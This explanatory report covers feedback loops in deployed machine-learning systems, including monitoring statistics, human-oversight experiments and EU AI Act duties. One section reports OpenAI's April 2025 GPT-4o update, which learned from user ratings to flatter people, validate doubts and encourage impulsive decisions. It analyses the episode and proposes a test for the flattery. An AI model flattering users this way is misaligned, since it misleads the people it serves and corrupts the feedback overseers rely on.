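Real users, unlike simulated ones, get bored, change their tastes and find things elsewhere. The simulation tool *T-RECS* (2021) includes a new version of the experiment, so other researchers can test different assumptions about users.

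The loop also biases the usual test of a replacement recommender. A team typically hides some of the recorded clicks and checks how well the new recommender predicts them. But the old recommender helped to produce those clicks, so the test favours programs that resemble it. In the song example, a new program that recommended X and Y equally would score worse than one that recommended only X. For a recommender, the equivalent of a sealed human test set is a set of clicks on items that the service showed at random. Chaney and colleagues also advise services to log which recommender was in use for each click. In a preliminary trial, they found that weighting clicks to correct for the recommender's influence could make users both less alike and happier with their choices.

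### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbots also learn from their users' reactions. One case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published its own account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

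In the last stage of training, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tried it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

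Giving user ratings more weight can make training favour flattery, even if nobody asked for it. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 0.80 and a flattering one at 0.75, while 70% of users approve of the frank answer and 85% approve of the flattering one. If user ratings count for 20% of the total score, the frank answer wins by 0.78 to 0.77. If they count for 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.77, although the main signal still scores the frank one higher.

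Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, including tests of behaviour, and the results generally looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. But none of the tests OpenAI uses to decide on a release measured flattery, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. The trial was a weak check because it relied on user ratings, preferences and usage. If people rate flattery highly, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in such a trial.

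Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that this one's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the good scores over the testers' impressions, which it now calls the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late that night. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI responded quickly, but ChatGPT's users, rather than OpenAI, had tested the model for flattery. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

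OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The company changed several things at once, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. It could have measured the effect by training otherwise identical versions of the model with and without the new signal. The episode also covers only one pass through the feedback loop, because OpenAI withdrew the model before its users' ratings could shape another model.

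OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on human impressions even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

A simple test for flattery is to ask a model the same factual question twice, once as someone who believes the answer is yes and once as someone who believes it is no, and count how often the model changes its answer to agree. People can write a few hundred such pairs and keep them secret. The score doesn't depend on whether users like the answers, so a model can't improve it by pleasing them.

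Tests like this only cover problems that somebody has thought of, so the testers' impressions matter too. These are hard to act on because, as the newsletter Interconnects points out in its commentary on the episode, odd models are common in development, it can be difficult to say what is wrong with them, and relying on such judgements feels risky. A company can make the impressions easier to act on by having testers compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which, and record their views before they see any scores. If the two versions were equally good, the chance that at least eight out of ten testers would prefer the old one would be about 5%. A result like that deserves as much weight as a bad score on any other test, even if none of the eight can explain why they preferred the old version.

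## From an alarm to a human decision

Some of OpenAI's testers noticed that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. People can also fail to act on a statistical alarm. Someone has to work out what caused it, and someone needs the authority to change or stop the system.

Monitoring software does little of the work between an alarm and a human decision. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, found that detection and alerting are mostly automatic, while people still set up the monitors and investigate the results. There is little evidence on how well this combination works. Of the 78 sources that propose a method or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation and only nine report a test in a live system.

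### The alarm load

Suppose a lender tests 50 quantities every week, such as the default rate and the share of applicants from each district, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, the lender will get an average of 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a week, or 130 a year. If each takes three hours to investigate, that adds up to 7.5 hours a week, almost a full working day. Related quantities tend to set off alarms together, so some weeks will have few false alarms and others will have many.

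Real changes are far less common. If one happens every ten weeks and the tests catch 80% of them, only about 1 alarm in 32 is real. Someone who ignores an alarm will therefore nearly always be right. Singh calls the result alarm fatigue, in which engineers start to ignore the alarms or switch them off.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each quantity then sets off an alarm only at the 0.1% level, and the lender gets about one false alarm every 20 weeks. Another option is to keep the 5% level but act only if the same quantity sets off an alarm two weeks running. Both rules detect real changes later. In the table below, a small shift is twice the typical chance variation in a weekly figure (its standard error), and a larger shift is three times that variation.

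| Rule for 50 weekly tests | False alarms per year | Average wait, larger shift | Average wait, small shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level | 130 | 1.2 weeks | 1.9 weeks |
| 5% level, two weeks running | 6.5 | 2.6 weeks | 5.7 weeks |
| 0.1% level (Bonferroni) | 2.6 | 2.6 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

These figures assume that the weekly batches are independent and that the initial data set is large enough for its sampling error to be negligible. The last column matters most because feedback loops often start small. Waiting for a second week seems the better choice for a lender that can tolerate an alarm every two months.

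Singh's experiment doesn't help measure this trade-off. The paper reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but its tables list identical alarm counts with and without it. Larger batches can also reduce false alarms, as the same experiment showed for the population stability index.

A third rule, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, suits loops that affect many figures at once. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, to 10% for example. The analyst ranks the 50 p-values from smallest to largest (a p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed) and finds the highest rank $k$ for which

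$$p_{(k)} \le 0.1 \times \frac{k}{50}.$$

Every quantity up to that rank sets off an alarm. Suppose a loop affects ten quantities, and their p-values, the ten lowest that week, fall between 0.005 and 0.02. None is below the Bonferroni limit of 0.001. But the limit for the tenth rank is 0.02, so this procedure flags all ten.

The lender should choose its rule before it sees any results, because an analyst who sets the limit afterwards can explain away almost any figure. The written rule should state the smallest change that matters in practice, who receives the alarm, and how soon that person has to respond. The team can test the rule by dividing the initial data into weeks and counting how often the alarm would have gone off before the system existed. If the rule later produces too many false alarms, the team can change the limit for future weeks, but it shouldn't use the new limit to close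 an alarm that is already open.

### Choosing which loops to watch

Tracking fewer quantities also reduces false alarms. With ten quantities instead of 50, the 5% level produces one false alarm every two weeks. But the ten have to be the right ones, and choosing them usually takes both statisticians and the people who use the system.

In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) examined two checklists for governments buying AI, one from the Canadian government and one from the World Economic Forum, and talked to officials in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. Both checklists recommend monitoring a system after purchase, but neither prescribes measures or a schedule. Zick and colleagues conclude that a computational expert and a domain expert should work out together which feedback loops to monitor.

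One of their examples shows why both are necessary. An algorithm gives health resources to the people it predicts will be most ill, and measures illness by how much care they have used. People with poor access to care have used little, so the algorithm gives them fewer resources, and they then use even less care. A statistician who checks the predictions against later use will find them accurate. A nurse may know that some very ill patients rarely come in, but not that the algorithm treats their absence as good health. Together they could decide to track the care that equally ill people receive in different neighbourhoods.

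Zick and colleagues also asked a Harvard research group to find ways to comply with the World Economic Forum's checklist while defeating its purpose. In one example, a vendor of software for prioritising vaccinations supplies the age, gender, race and insurance status of the patients in its training data. A purchasing officer may accept that list, but an expert would ask how many patients had weak immune systems or worked on the front line.

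A team can combine the two kinds of knowledge by drawing the system's cycle on a single sheet and going through it step by step. The domain expert explains who might behave differently because of the system, and the technical expert identifies the data column where the change would appear. If there is no such column, the team has found a gap in its records before it causes a problem.

The list of systems to watch can have gaps too. An official told Zick and colleagues about a welfare system that had escaped scrutiny because the agency hadn't set out to buy AI. Caseworkers still judged every claim, but an AI component set the order in which they saw the claims. If caseworkers don't get through the whole queue, that order determines which claims have an outcome on record.

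### Finding the cause

Suppose the lender's alarm goes off because applicants under 25 have fallen from 20% to 14% of all applications. The scorecard may have discouraged them, but many other explanations are possible. It makes sense to start with the easiest check, which could also invalidate all the others.

The data team first checks whether the way applications are recorded has changed. A new form may have made the date of birth optional, or a partner website may have stopped passing on applications. The team can test for a software change by running an old batch of raw files through the current software and comparing the result with the stored version. If the same files now produce a different age distribution, the software has changed, and the team can stop there. The team should look at counts as well as shares, because the share of young applicants also falls if older people apply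 more often.

The team next checks when the decline began. If it began two weeks before the latest model went into use, that model didn't start it, although an earlier version may have. For outcomes that take months to appear, the team should group cases by the date of the decision, because a default in September may be on a loan the lender approved in March under a different model.

The third step is to compare the affected cases with cases the system did not influence, ideally a holdout group. If applications from young people fell just as much at branches that don't use the scorecard, the cause is probably something general, such as a rise in youth unemployment. If they fell only at branches that do, the scorecard is the most likely cause. Without a holdout group, the team can compare districts where the model refused many young people with districts where it refused few, though these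 districts may also differ in other ways.

The last step is to consult an outside measure, such as a credit bureau's count of loan applications by age across all lenders. If young people still apply elsewhere as often as before, this lender has driven them away or a competitor has attracted them. Interviewing a few dozen former customers might show which. This step comes last because outside figures are slow to obtain and rarely match the lender's categories.

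Diagnosis can be difficult even with good records, because a fault in one part of a system often causes symptoms in another. None of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed covered monitoring of all five layers of a system, from data preparation to the business that uses the predictions. Most concentrated on the model. A team that monitored mainly the model would notice the missing young applicants, but might have no record of the change to the form.

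Some investigations will end without a clear answer, so the written rule should set a deadline after which the team treats the system as the cause until someone shows otherwise.

### Possible responses

A drift alarm should pause automatic retraining until a person has looked at the cause. Naveed and colleagues list automatic retraining among the responses in use, and it works well if the world has changed and the model is out of date. But if the model caused the change, the new records contain the resulting distortion, and a model retrained on them will learn it.

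| Response | What it achieves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Hold retraining | Keeps new distorted records out of the model | The current model still shapes the data |
| Return to an earlier model | Removes what recent retraining added | The earlier model may be out of date or have the same loop |
| Collect a random sample | Provides outcomes for cases that the system would have excluded | It takes time, and some of the extra cases turn out badly |
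| Reweight the records | Corrects for unequal chances of selection | It can't replace records that don't exist |
| Retire the system | Ends the system's influence on new decisions | The old procedure may have a loop of its own |

Pausing retraining disrupts little and is easy to reverse, so a team can do it on suspicion alone. The other responses depend on the diagnosis. If patrols still visit every area but visit some too often, reweighting or the urn correction may be enough. If the police have stopped visiting an area, only new patrols there can produce the missing records. The lender whose young applicants have disappeared has to change the rule that discouraged them and tell people it has done so, because neither reweighting nor random approvals will bring them back.

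Returning to an earlier model or retiring the system doesn't undo the effects it has already had. On X, people kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to, even after researchers switched it off for them. A lender that goes back to last year's scorecard will still feed it this year's credit histories, which reflect the newer scorecard's decisions. The team should mark the records from the affected period so that nobody later uses them as ordinary training data.

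Some systems are too useful to withdraw completely, but the organisation can still restrict them. For instance, it can use the scorecard only to approve loans and send every refusal to a loan officer.

### Checking that the repair worked

If an alarm stops after a team adjusts the model, that is only weak evidence that the adjustment fixed a problem. When a weekly test has a 5% false alarm rate, a false alarm has a 95% chance of disappearing the following week whatever anyone does. A team that adjusts the model after every false alarm will therefore seem to succeed 19 times out of 20.

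A better test is to make the repair in a random half of the branches first. The team should write down beforehand which figure ought to change, by how much and by when. Suppose the lender returns to its earlier scorecard in those branches and hopes to raise the share of young applicants from 14% to at least 17%. By the formula used earlier for holdout groups, it needs about 2,300 applications from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise. With 500 applications a week in each half, that takes about five weeks, or longer if branches differ a lot. Young people may need months to notice that the lender has become more welcoming, so a lack of change after five weeks wouldn't prove that the repair had failed.

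The team should check that the figure is moving towards the value in the holdout group or the outside measure, because a figure that has stopped changing may have settled at the wrong level. After a successful repair, the alarm will still compare new batches with the initial data, so it may go off again as the figure returns to normal if the population has changed since that data was collected.

### Who does what, and who may stop the system

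When an alarm goes to a shared mailbox, no one is responsible for acting on it. Naveed and colleagues conclude that monitoring depends on clearly assigned responsibilities and procedures for escalating problems, as well as on accurate tests. The lender could divide these responsibilities as described below. A hospital would need to react faster, and a small charity could combine some of the roles.

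| Who | Regular work | After an alarm | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data team | Runs the tests every week and keeps the initial data and logs | Checks recording and timing within two days | May hold retraining |
| Domain experts, such as loan officers | Discuss trends and overrides with the data team every month | Look for causes in the daily work | May switch to the backup procedure |
| Independent reviewer | Repeats a sample of the tests every quarter and examines closed alarms | Checks the diagnosis and the repair | May stop the system and must approve a restart |
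| Affected people | Report problems and comment on published results | Describe how the system has changed their behaviour | May demand a review |

In this arrangement, one person can pause the system, but restarting it requires a second opinion. This makes sense if a short pause does little harm, as with a lender that can go back to manual decisions for a week. Switching off a sepsis alert that nurses have come to rely on is more dangerous. The hospital therefore needs a backup procedure that staff have practised, or the person with the authority to stop the system may not dare to do so.

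The independent reviewer shouldn't report to a manager who bought the system or whose targets depend on it. Outside experts can fill the role, but agencies may not call them in voluntarily. Some of the governments that Zick and colleagues spoke to had expert units for this purpose, but officials said it was hard to get agencies to ask these units for help. A rule that sends certain alarms to the reviewer automatically would avoid this problem.

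Affected people may notice a feedback loop that the data can't show. Someone who has stopped applying for loans leaves no record, but can still tell a consumer group why. To contribute, such people need to know what the system does. Zick and colleagues recommend that governments publish as much as they safely can about a system's training data, performance and later monitoring, because even good experts miss errors. They found that officials shared relatively little in practice.

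All of this requires staff, who are scarce. Hiring and training qualified people is a barrier to monitoring, and so is expanding human monitoring as fast as organisations introduce new systems. NIST, the US standards agency, lists both in its summary of *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a 2026 report by Rao, Keller and colleagues.

### How well people catch a model's errors

Human oversight in government most often means having a person review individual decisions. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argues that they have two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies require. They follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse. Green notes an exception among child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Second, the policies make flawed algorithms seem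 safe, so agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility while front-line staff take the blame.

Organisations have a reason to add a human reviewer even if the reviewer catches nothing, because a person's approval may make the procedure more acceptable. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* that people regard decisions by machines as less fair than decisions by human judges.

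Reviewers may also lack time. Green has since pointed out that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). But time pressure can't fully explain why reviewers miss errors, because people also miss them in easy tasks with no deadline.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The experimenters randomly attributed the proposal to a human colleague or to an AI. The teachers then gave their own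 mark.

When the proposal was too harsh, the teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had made it, and by 1.6 if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposal was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference.

The label effect is real but modest. Under either label, the teachers removed only about half of a three-point error, even with the list of correct answers in front of them, and this seems at least as important. The label effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

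Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers who saw the harsh AI as more competent. This explanation is doubtful because they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both scenarios. The experiment covered only one exercise per teacher. A teacher who reviews hundreds of AI marks might learn to distrust them or stop looking closely.

Glickman and Sharot (2024) found in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that repeated exposure to an AI's judgements can change reviewers' own. They showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

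A second set of 50 people then did the task with the network's help. On each trial, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer, and could change theirs. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the two disagreed. More importantly, their *first* answers drifted. Before working with the network, they chose "more sad" 50% of the time, and in the last block of trials they did so 61% of the time. This drift did not occur when people knew they were seeing other people's answers. When the experimenters presented the network's answers as human, the figure rose only to 55%, so both the answers and the AI label contributed to the drift.

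In another task, people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points pushed people's estimates up by about two points. An algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two algorithms had equally strong effects, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more. A reviewer's assurance that a model has not influenced them is therefore poor evidence.

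It isn't clear how long such effects last, and judging faces in half a second is very different from reviewing a loan. The results also support using accurate models, since people who worked with an accurate algorithm got better at the task themselves.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified images made of dark and light cells. Those advised by a biased AI made more errors than people without help, but only on the kind of image the AI got wrong. They made almost no errors on the rest, so the task was easy.

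Warnings seem to help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that people took on less of an AI's bias if the experimenters had told them it could make mistakes. Afterwards, 93% of the warned group said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others. People who followed more of the bad advice also tended to find the AI more helpful, so a user satisfaction survey would be a poor way to check a review process.

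In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) describes similar habits among US officials who investigate fraud. They rely too much on an AI's risk score and favour familiar kinds of fraud. Ugale regards this as predictable behaviour under pressure and wants agencies to test how people use a tool as well as how accurate its model is. The preference for familiar fraud is a particular problem in a feedback loop, because if investigators confirm only the types they know, a model trained on their findings will learn to look for those types.

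### When overrides become labels

A reviewer's decision often ends up in the training data, which makes the reviewer part of the loop they are supposed to watch. If a teacher changes an AI's mark from 5 to 8, the next model learns from the 8. If the teacher leaves the mark alone, the next model learns from the 5, which looks in the data as if a human expert had chosen it.

The effect depends on two numbers. Let $r$ be the share of the model's error that remains after review, and let $g$ be the factor by which retraining enlarges an error in the labels. If developers retrain only on the latest reviewed cases, each round multiplies the error by

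$$r \times g.$$

In the Greek experiment, $r$ was about a half for harsh marks from an AI. If retraining only copies the labels, so that $g$ is 1, an error of 3 points shrinks to about 1.6 and then to 0.8, and even imperfect reviewers would eventually correct the model. But in the experiment with faces, the network turned a 3-point bias into a 15-point one, so $g$ was about 5. With $r$ at a half, the error would then grow by a factor of about 2.5 every round.

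The tasks are too different for this comparison to be a forecast, but it does suggest what to measure. Glickman and Sharot found that $g$ depended on how consistent the labels were. When they switched 3% of perfectly accurate labels to "more sad", the network's bias was also 3%. When the labels were random except for the same small bias, the network's output was "more sad" every time. If the labels contain no other pattern, a network is most accurate when it always outputs the more common one. Clear rules that lead reviewers to decide similar cases the same way can therefore slow a loop, even if the reviewers share a small bias.

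The share $r$ can also rise over time if reviewers absorb the model's bias. If Glickman and Sharot had trained a second network on the last block of answers from people who had worked with the first, its training data would have had a bias of 11 points instead of three.

An organisation should store the model's suggestion, the reviewer's final decision and the reason for any override as separate entries. It can also have reviewers decide a small random sample of cases, perhaps 5%, without seeing the suggestion. Suppose reviewers agree with the model in 80% of these blind cases and in 92% of the ordinary ones. The 12-point difference measures how much the suggestion influences them. The blind decisions are also the best labels for retraining, although a reviewer who has worked with the model for a year may have absorbed some of its bias.

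If the override rate falls from 10% to 3%, the model may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped paying attention. To check whether reviewers are still catching errors, a supervisor can insert some deliberately wrong suggestions and count how many they correct, as long as someone intercepts the ones they miss before anyone is affected. If reviewers catch 26 out of 40, the estimated catch rate is 65%, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

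### Institutions and working relationships

Green concludes that governments should stop relying on individual reviewers as their main protection and proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Green also wants agencies to track overrides once a system is in use.

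This would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of on the caseworker who failed to spot an error. It is weak against feedback loops because approval comes before adoption, when there are no data from the deployed system. Making approval expire after a year or two would solve this if the agency had to submit its monitoring results to renew it.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on relationships between people, including the professionals who use a system, its developers, and the people its decisions affect. Banks worries that professionals will consult their colleagues less once an AI gives them confident answers, and so lose some of the expertise that oversight requires. Developers should study how professionals work, and professionals can help collect and correct data.

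Banks's essay is an argument and doesn't test whether better relationships lead to better oversight. Nearly all the experiments above study people judging single cases alone, so they don't answer the question either. Researchers have hardly studied how well a team interprets a chart of monthly trends. Naveed and colleagues found only two user studies among the 78 sources that propose a monitoring method or tool, and NIST lists the lack of research on human-AI feedback loops as a gap.

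Still, working together should help. None of the ten loan officers in the earlier example could tell from their own files that applications from one neighbourhood had fallen. If they meet once a month and add up their files, they will see the drop. A developer at the same meeting can check whether the scorecard changed, and someone from the neighbourhood may know why people stopped applying.

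## What law and standards require

The EU's AI Act divides the work of monitoring an AI system between its provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. A bank that buys a credit scorecard is a deployer, and a bank that builds one for its own use is both provider and deployer. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed most of the duties described below.

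### Which systems the Act covers

Nearly all the duties that matter for feedback loops apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, credit and policing. It is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess that product.

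The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the list in Annex III is exhaustive and that human involvement doesn't affect whether a purpose is on it. A provider therefore can't avoid the rules just by adding a human reviewer. A provider can exempt a listed system that does only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people.

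| System | Likely status | Main requirements start |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard for consumer loans | High-risk (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Score for a detained suspect's risk of reoffending | High-risk (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Sepsis alert sold as a medical device | High-risk if device law requires an outside assessment (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Forecast of where burglaries will happen | Not high-risk, according to the draft guidelines | None |
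| Music or film recommender | Not on the list | None |

The Digital Services Act separately requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce risks and to undergo audits. These duties can cover recommenders, which the AI Act's sentence on feedback loops does not cover.

### The sentence on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that possibly biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also address any such feedback loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

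This duty requires the provider to design the system well, but it doesn't require anyone to measure whether a loop has formed. The word "input" also causes some difficulty, because the Act defines input data as what a system uses to produce an output, and defines training data separately. In the sepsis example, treatment changes patients' outcomes, which later become training data, so a very literal reader could conclude that such a loop is outside Article 15(4).

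In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) more sensibly read the sentence as covering new training data that a system's own decisions have biased. But they think it applies only to online learning, in which a model keeps updating as data arrive, so it would not cover a model that developers train once on a fixed data set.

Some argue that providers of fixed models may still have to deal with feedback loops, because Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act requires every high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. A fixed model can change the population it makes predictions about. If its accuracy then declines, the provider may be in breach of Article 15(1).

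The argument closes part of the gap, but accuracy is a poor guide to whether a loop is harmful. The sepsis model looked less accurate because doctors were preventing illness, and the radiotherapy model looked more accurate while more patients died. Under Article 15(1), the provider of the useful model would have more to explain than the provider of the harmful one. A patrol forecast whose mistakes produce records that agree with it could also meet the accuracy requirement, if Article 15 applied to it.

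The Act doesn't define "consistent". Nolte and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers often measure consistency by the variance of a score over time, which is how widely the score scatters around its average. Variance captures unexplained rises as well as falls, but it ignores the order of the scores. Accuracy of 70%, 75%, 80% and 85% in four successive quarters has the same variance as 75%, 85%, 70% and 80%. The first series is a steady trend, which a loop could produce, and the second may be noise. A standard that used variance alone would treat them as equally consistent.

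### Retraining every few months

Many systems fall between the two cases that Nolte and colleagues describe. A lender's scorecard doesn't update itself, but its developers may refit it every quarter on records that include the results of its own decisions.

On a narrow reading, such a system doesn't continue to learn, because each version is frozen until the provider replaces it. One of the Act's recitals supports this reading by describing adaptiveness as a self-learning capability that lets a system change while in use. On a broad reading, the system continues to learn in quarterly steps. The broad reading fits the rule's purpose better, since a model that developers refit by hand learns from the same distorted records as one that refits itself overnight.

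The Act's treatment of planned changes is another reason to prefer the broad reading. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a system meets the requirements. According to the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a change that the provider planned in the original assessment is not a substantial modification. Article 43(4) states this explicitly for systems that continue to learn. It would be odd if a provider could rely on Article 43(4) for its quarterly updates and then deny, when asked about feedback loops, that the system continues to learn.

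Article 10, on data governance, may matter more than either reading. It requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for possible biases, especially where outputs influence inputs for future operations. It also covers systems that don't continue to learn, so a provider that assembles a new training set each quarter would have to examine each one.

The 2026 amendment adds Article 4a, which also lets deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other systems, process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article mentions outputs that influence later inputs as a particular reason to do so. But it expressly creates no obligation to look for bias, and the organisation must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. An analyst who wants to compare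 groups over several years will therefore probably have to keep counts instead of individual records.

### Who has to watch what

| Provision | Who must act | Main duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logs | Whether the logs show how each case came to be selected |
| Article 14 | Provider | Make it possible for people to monitor, override and stop the system | Whether those people see trends or only single cases |
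| Article 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs | What to monitor if the instructions don't mention feedback loops |
| Article 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use | Which data to compare, and how to get outcomes from deployers |

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system after release. A good provider could include origin labels and selection probabilities in these logs, but the Act mentions neither. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for many feedback loops. A lender, for example, could delete the log before it knows whether the borrower repaid. In the Fundamental Rights Agency's simulations, some loops took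 more than a year to run away.

The initial data have even less protection, because the Act does not explicitly require providers to keep a frozen copy of them. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, and it must describe the training data and where they came from. That description is useful for checking what a column meant, but nobody can calculate a stability index from it.

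Article 14 covers both levels of human oversight, though unevenly. Overseers must be able to monitor the system's operation and detect anomalies and unexpected performance, which could include a slow change over many months. Most of the other abilities it lists concern one output at a time, such as interpreting it correctly or deciding to disregard it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough, because the Greek teachers corrected only about half of an error even with the correct answers in front of them.

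Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. But if the instructions list only error rates and downtime, a bank could follow them and never count the people who stopped applying. A deployer that controls the input data must also make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, which gives the bank a reason to track who applies.

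Article 72 contains the main duty of post-market monitoring. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which is useful because one hospital model can spoil the data for another.

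Article 72 refers only to data that deployers *may* provide, and the deployer usually holds the outcome data. For example, a vendor that sells a credit scorecard to a bank has the scorecard's predictions, but only the bank knows who repaid. A contract requiring the bank to return dated outcomes and its log of overrides would fix this, and the vendor should ask for one before the sale.

Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Commission's guidance on this duty was still a draft in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental-rights law. Providers must report an incident once they establish a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For most incidents, the deadline is 15 days after the provider learns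 of the incident. A feedback loop could lead to a serious incident, for example by causing unlawful discrimination. But feedback loops build up gradually, and the causal link is the hardest part to establish, so monitoring has to find most loops before the reporting duty applies.

### Forecasts about places and about people

The rules for predictive policing depend on whether a system makes predictions about places or about people. The European Commission's draft excludes from the high-risk category systems that predict where and when crimes are likely without linking the prediction to identifiable individuals, and systems that give neighbourhoods a crime score without profiling anyone. They are excluded because the relevant entries in Annex III concern assessments of natural persons, not locations.

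If the final guidelines keep this position, none of the duties in the table above will apply to the best-studied feedback loop. The urn model, the Oakland simulation and the Los Angeles trial all concern forecasts about places. The Commission's reading fits the wording of Annex III, but patrol forecasts still affect people, because residents of heavily patrolled areas are more likely to end up in police records. A system that also predicts which people will commit crimes in an area would be high-risk.

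The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The draft covers only classification, and guidance on the duties themselves was still to come. It doesn't bind courts, and national law may impose stricter conditions on the police.

Forecasts about people face much tighter rules. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely on the basis of profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover a system that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Scores that help decide on parole, for example, are classed as high-risk instead of banned. The Commission's separate guidelines on the ban warn that crime predictions may perpetuate or reinforce biases, as the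 Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes.

For high-risk police systems, the provider's monitoring duty under Article 72 doesn't cover the police's "sensitive operational data". This means data on preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes, if disclosing it could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Suppose officers check people with high risk scores more often, find more offences among them, and so raise those people's scores further. To detect this, the provider needs to know whom the officers checked, why, and what they found. Some of this information will be in open case files, which the police have good reason to protect.

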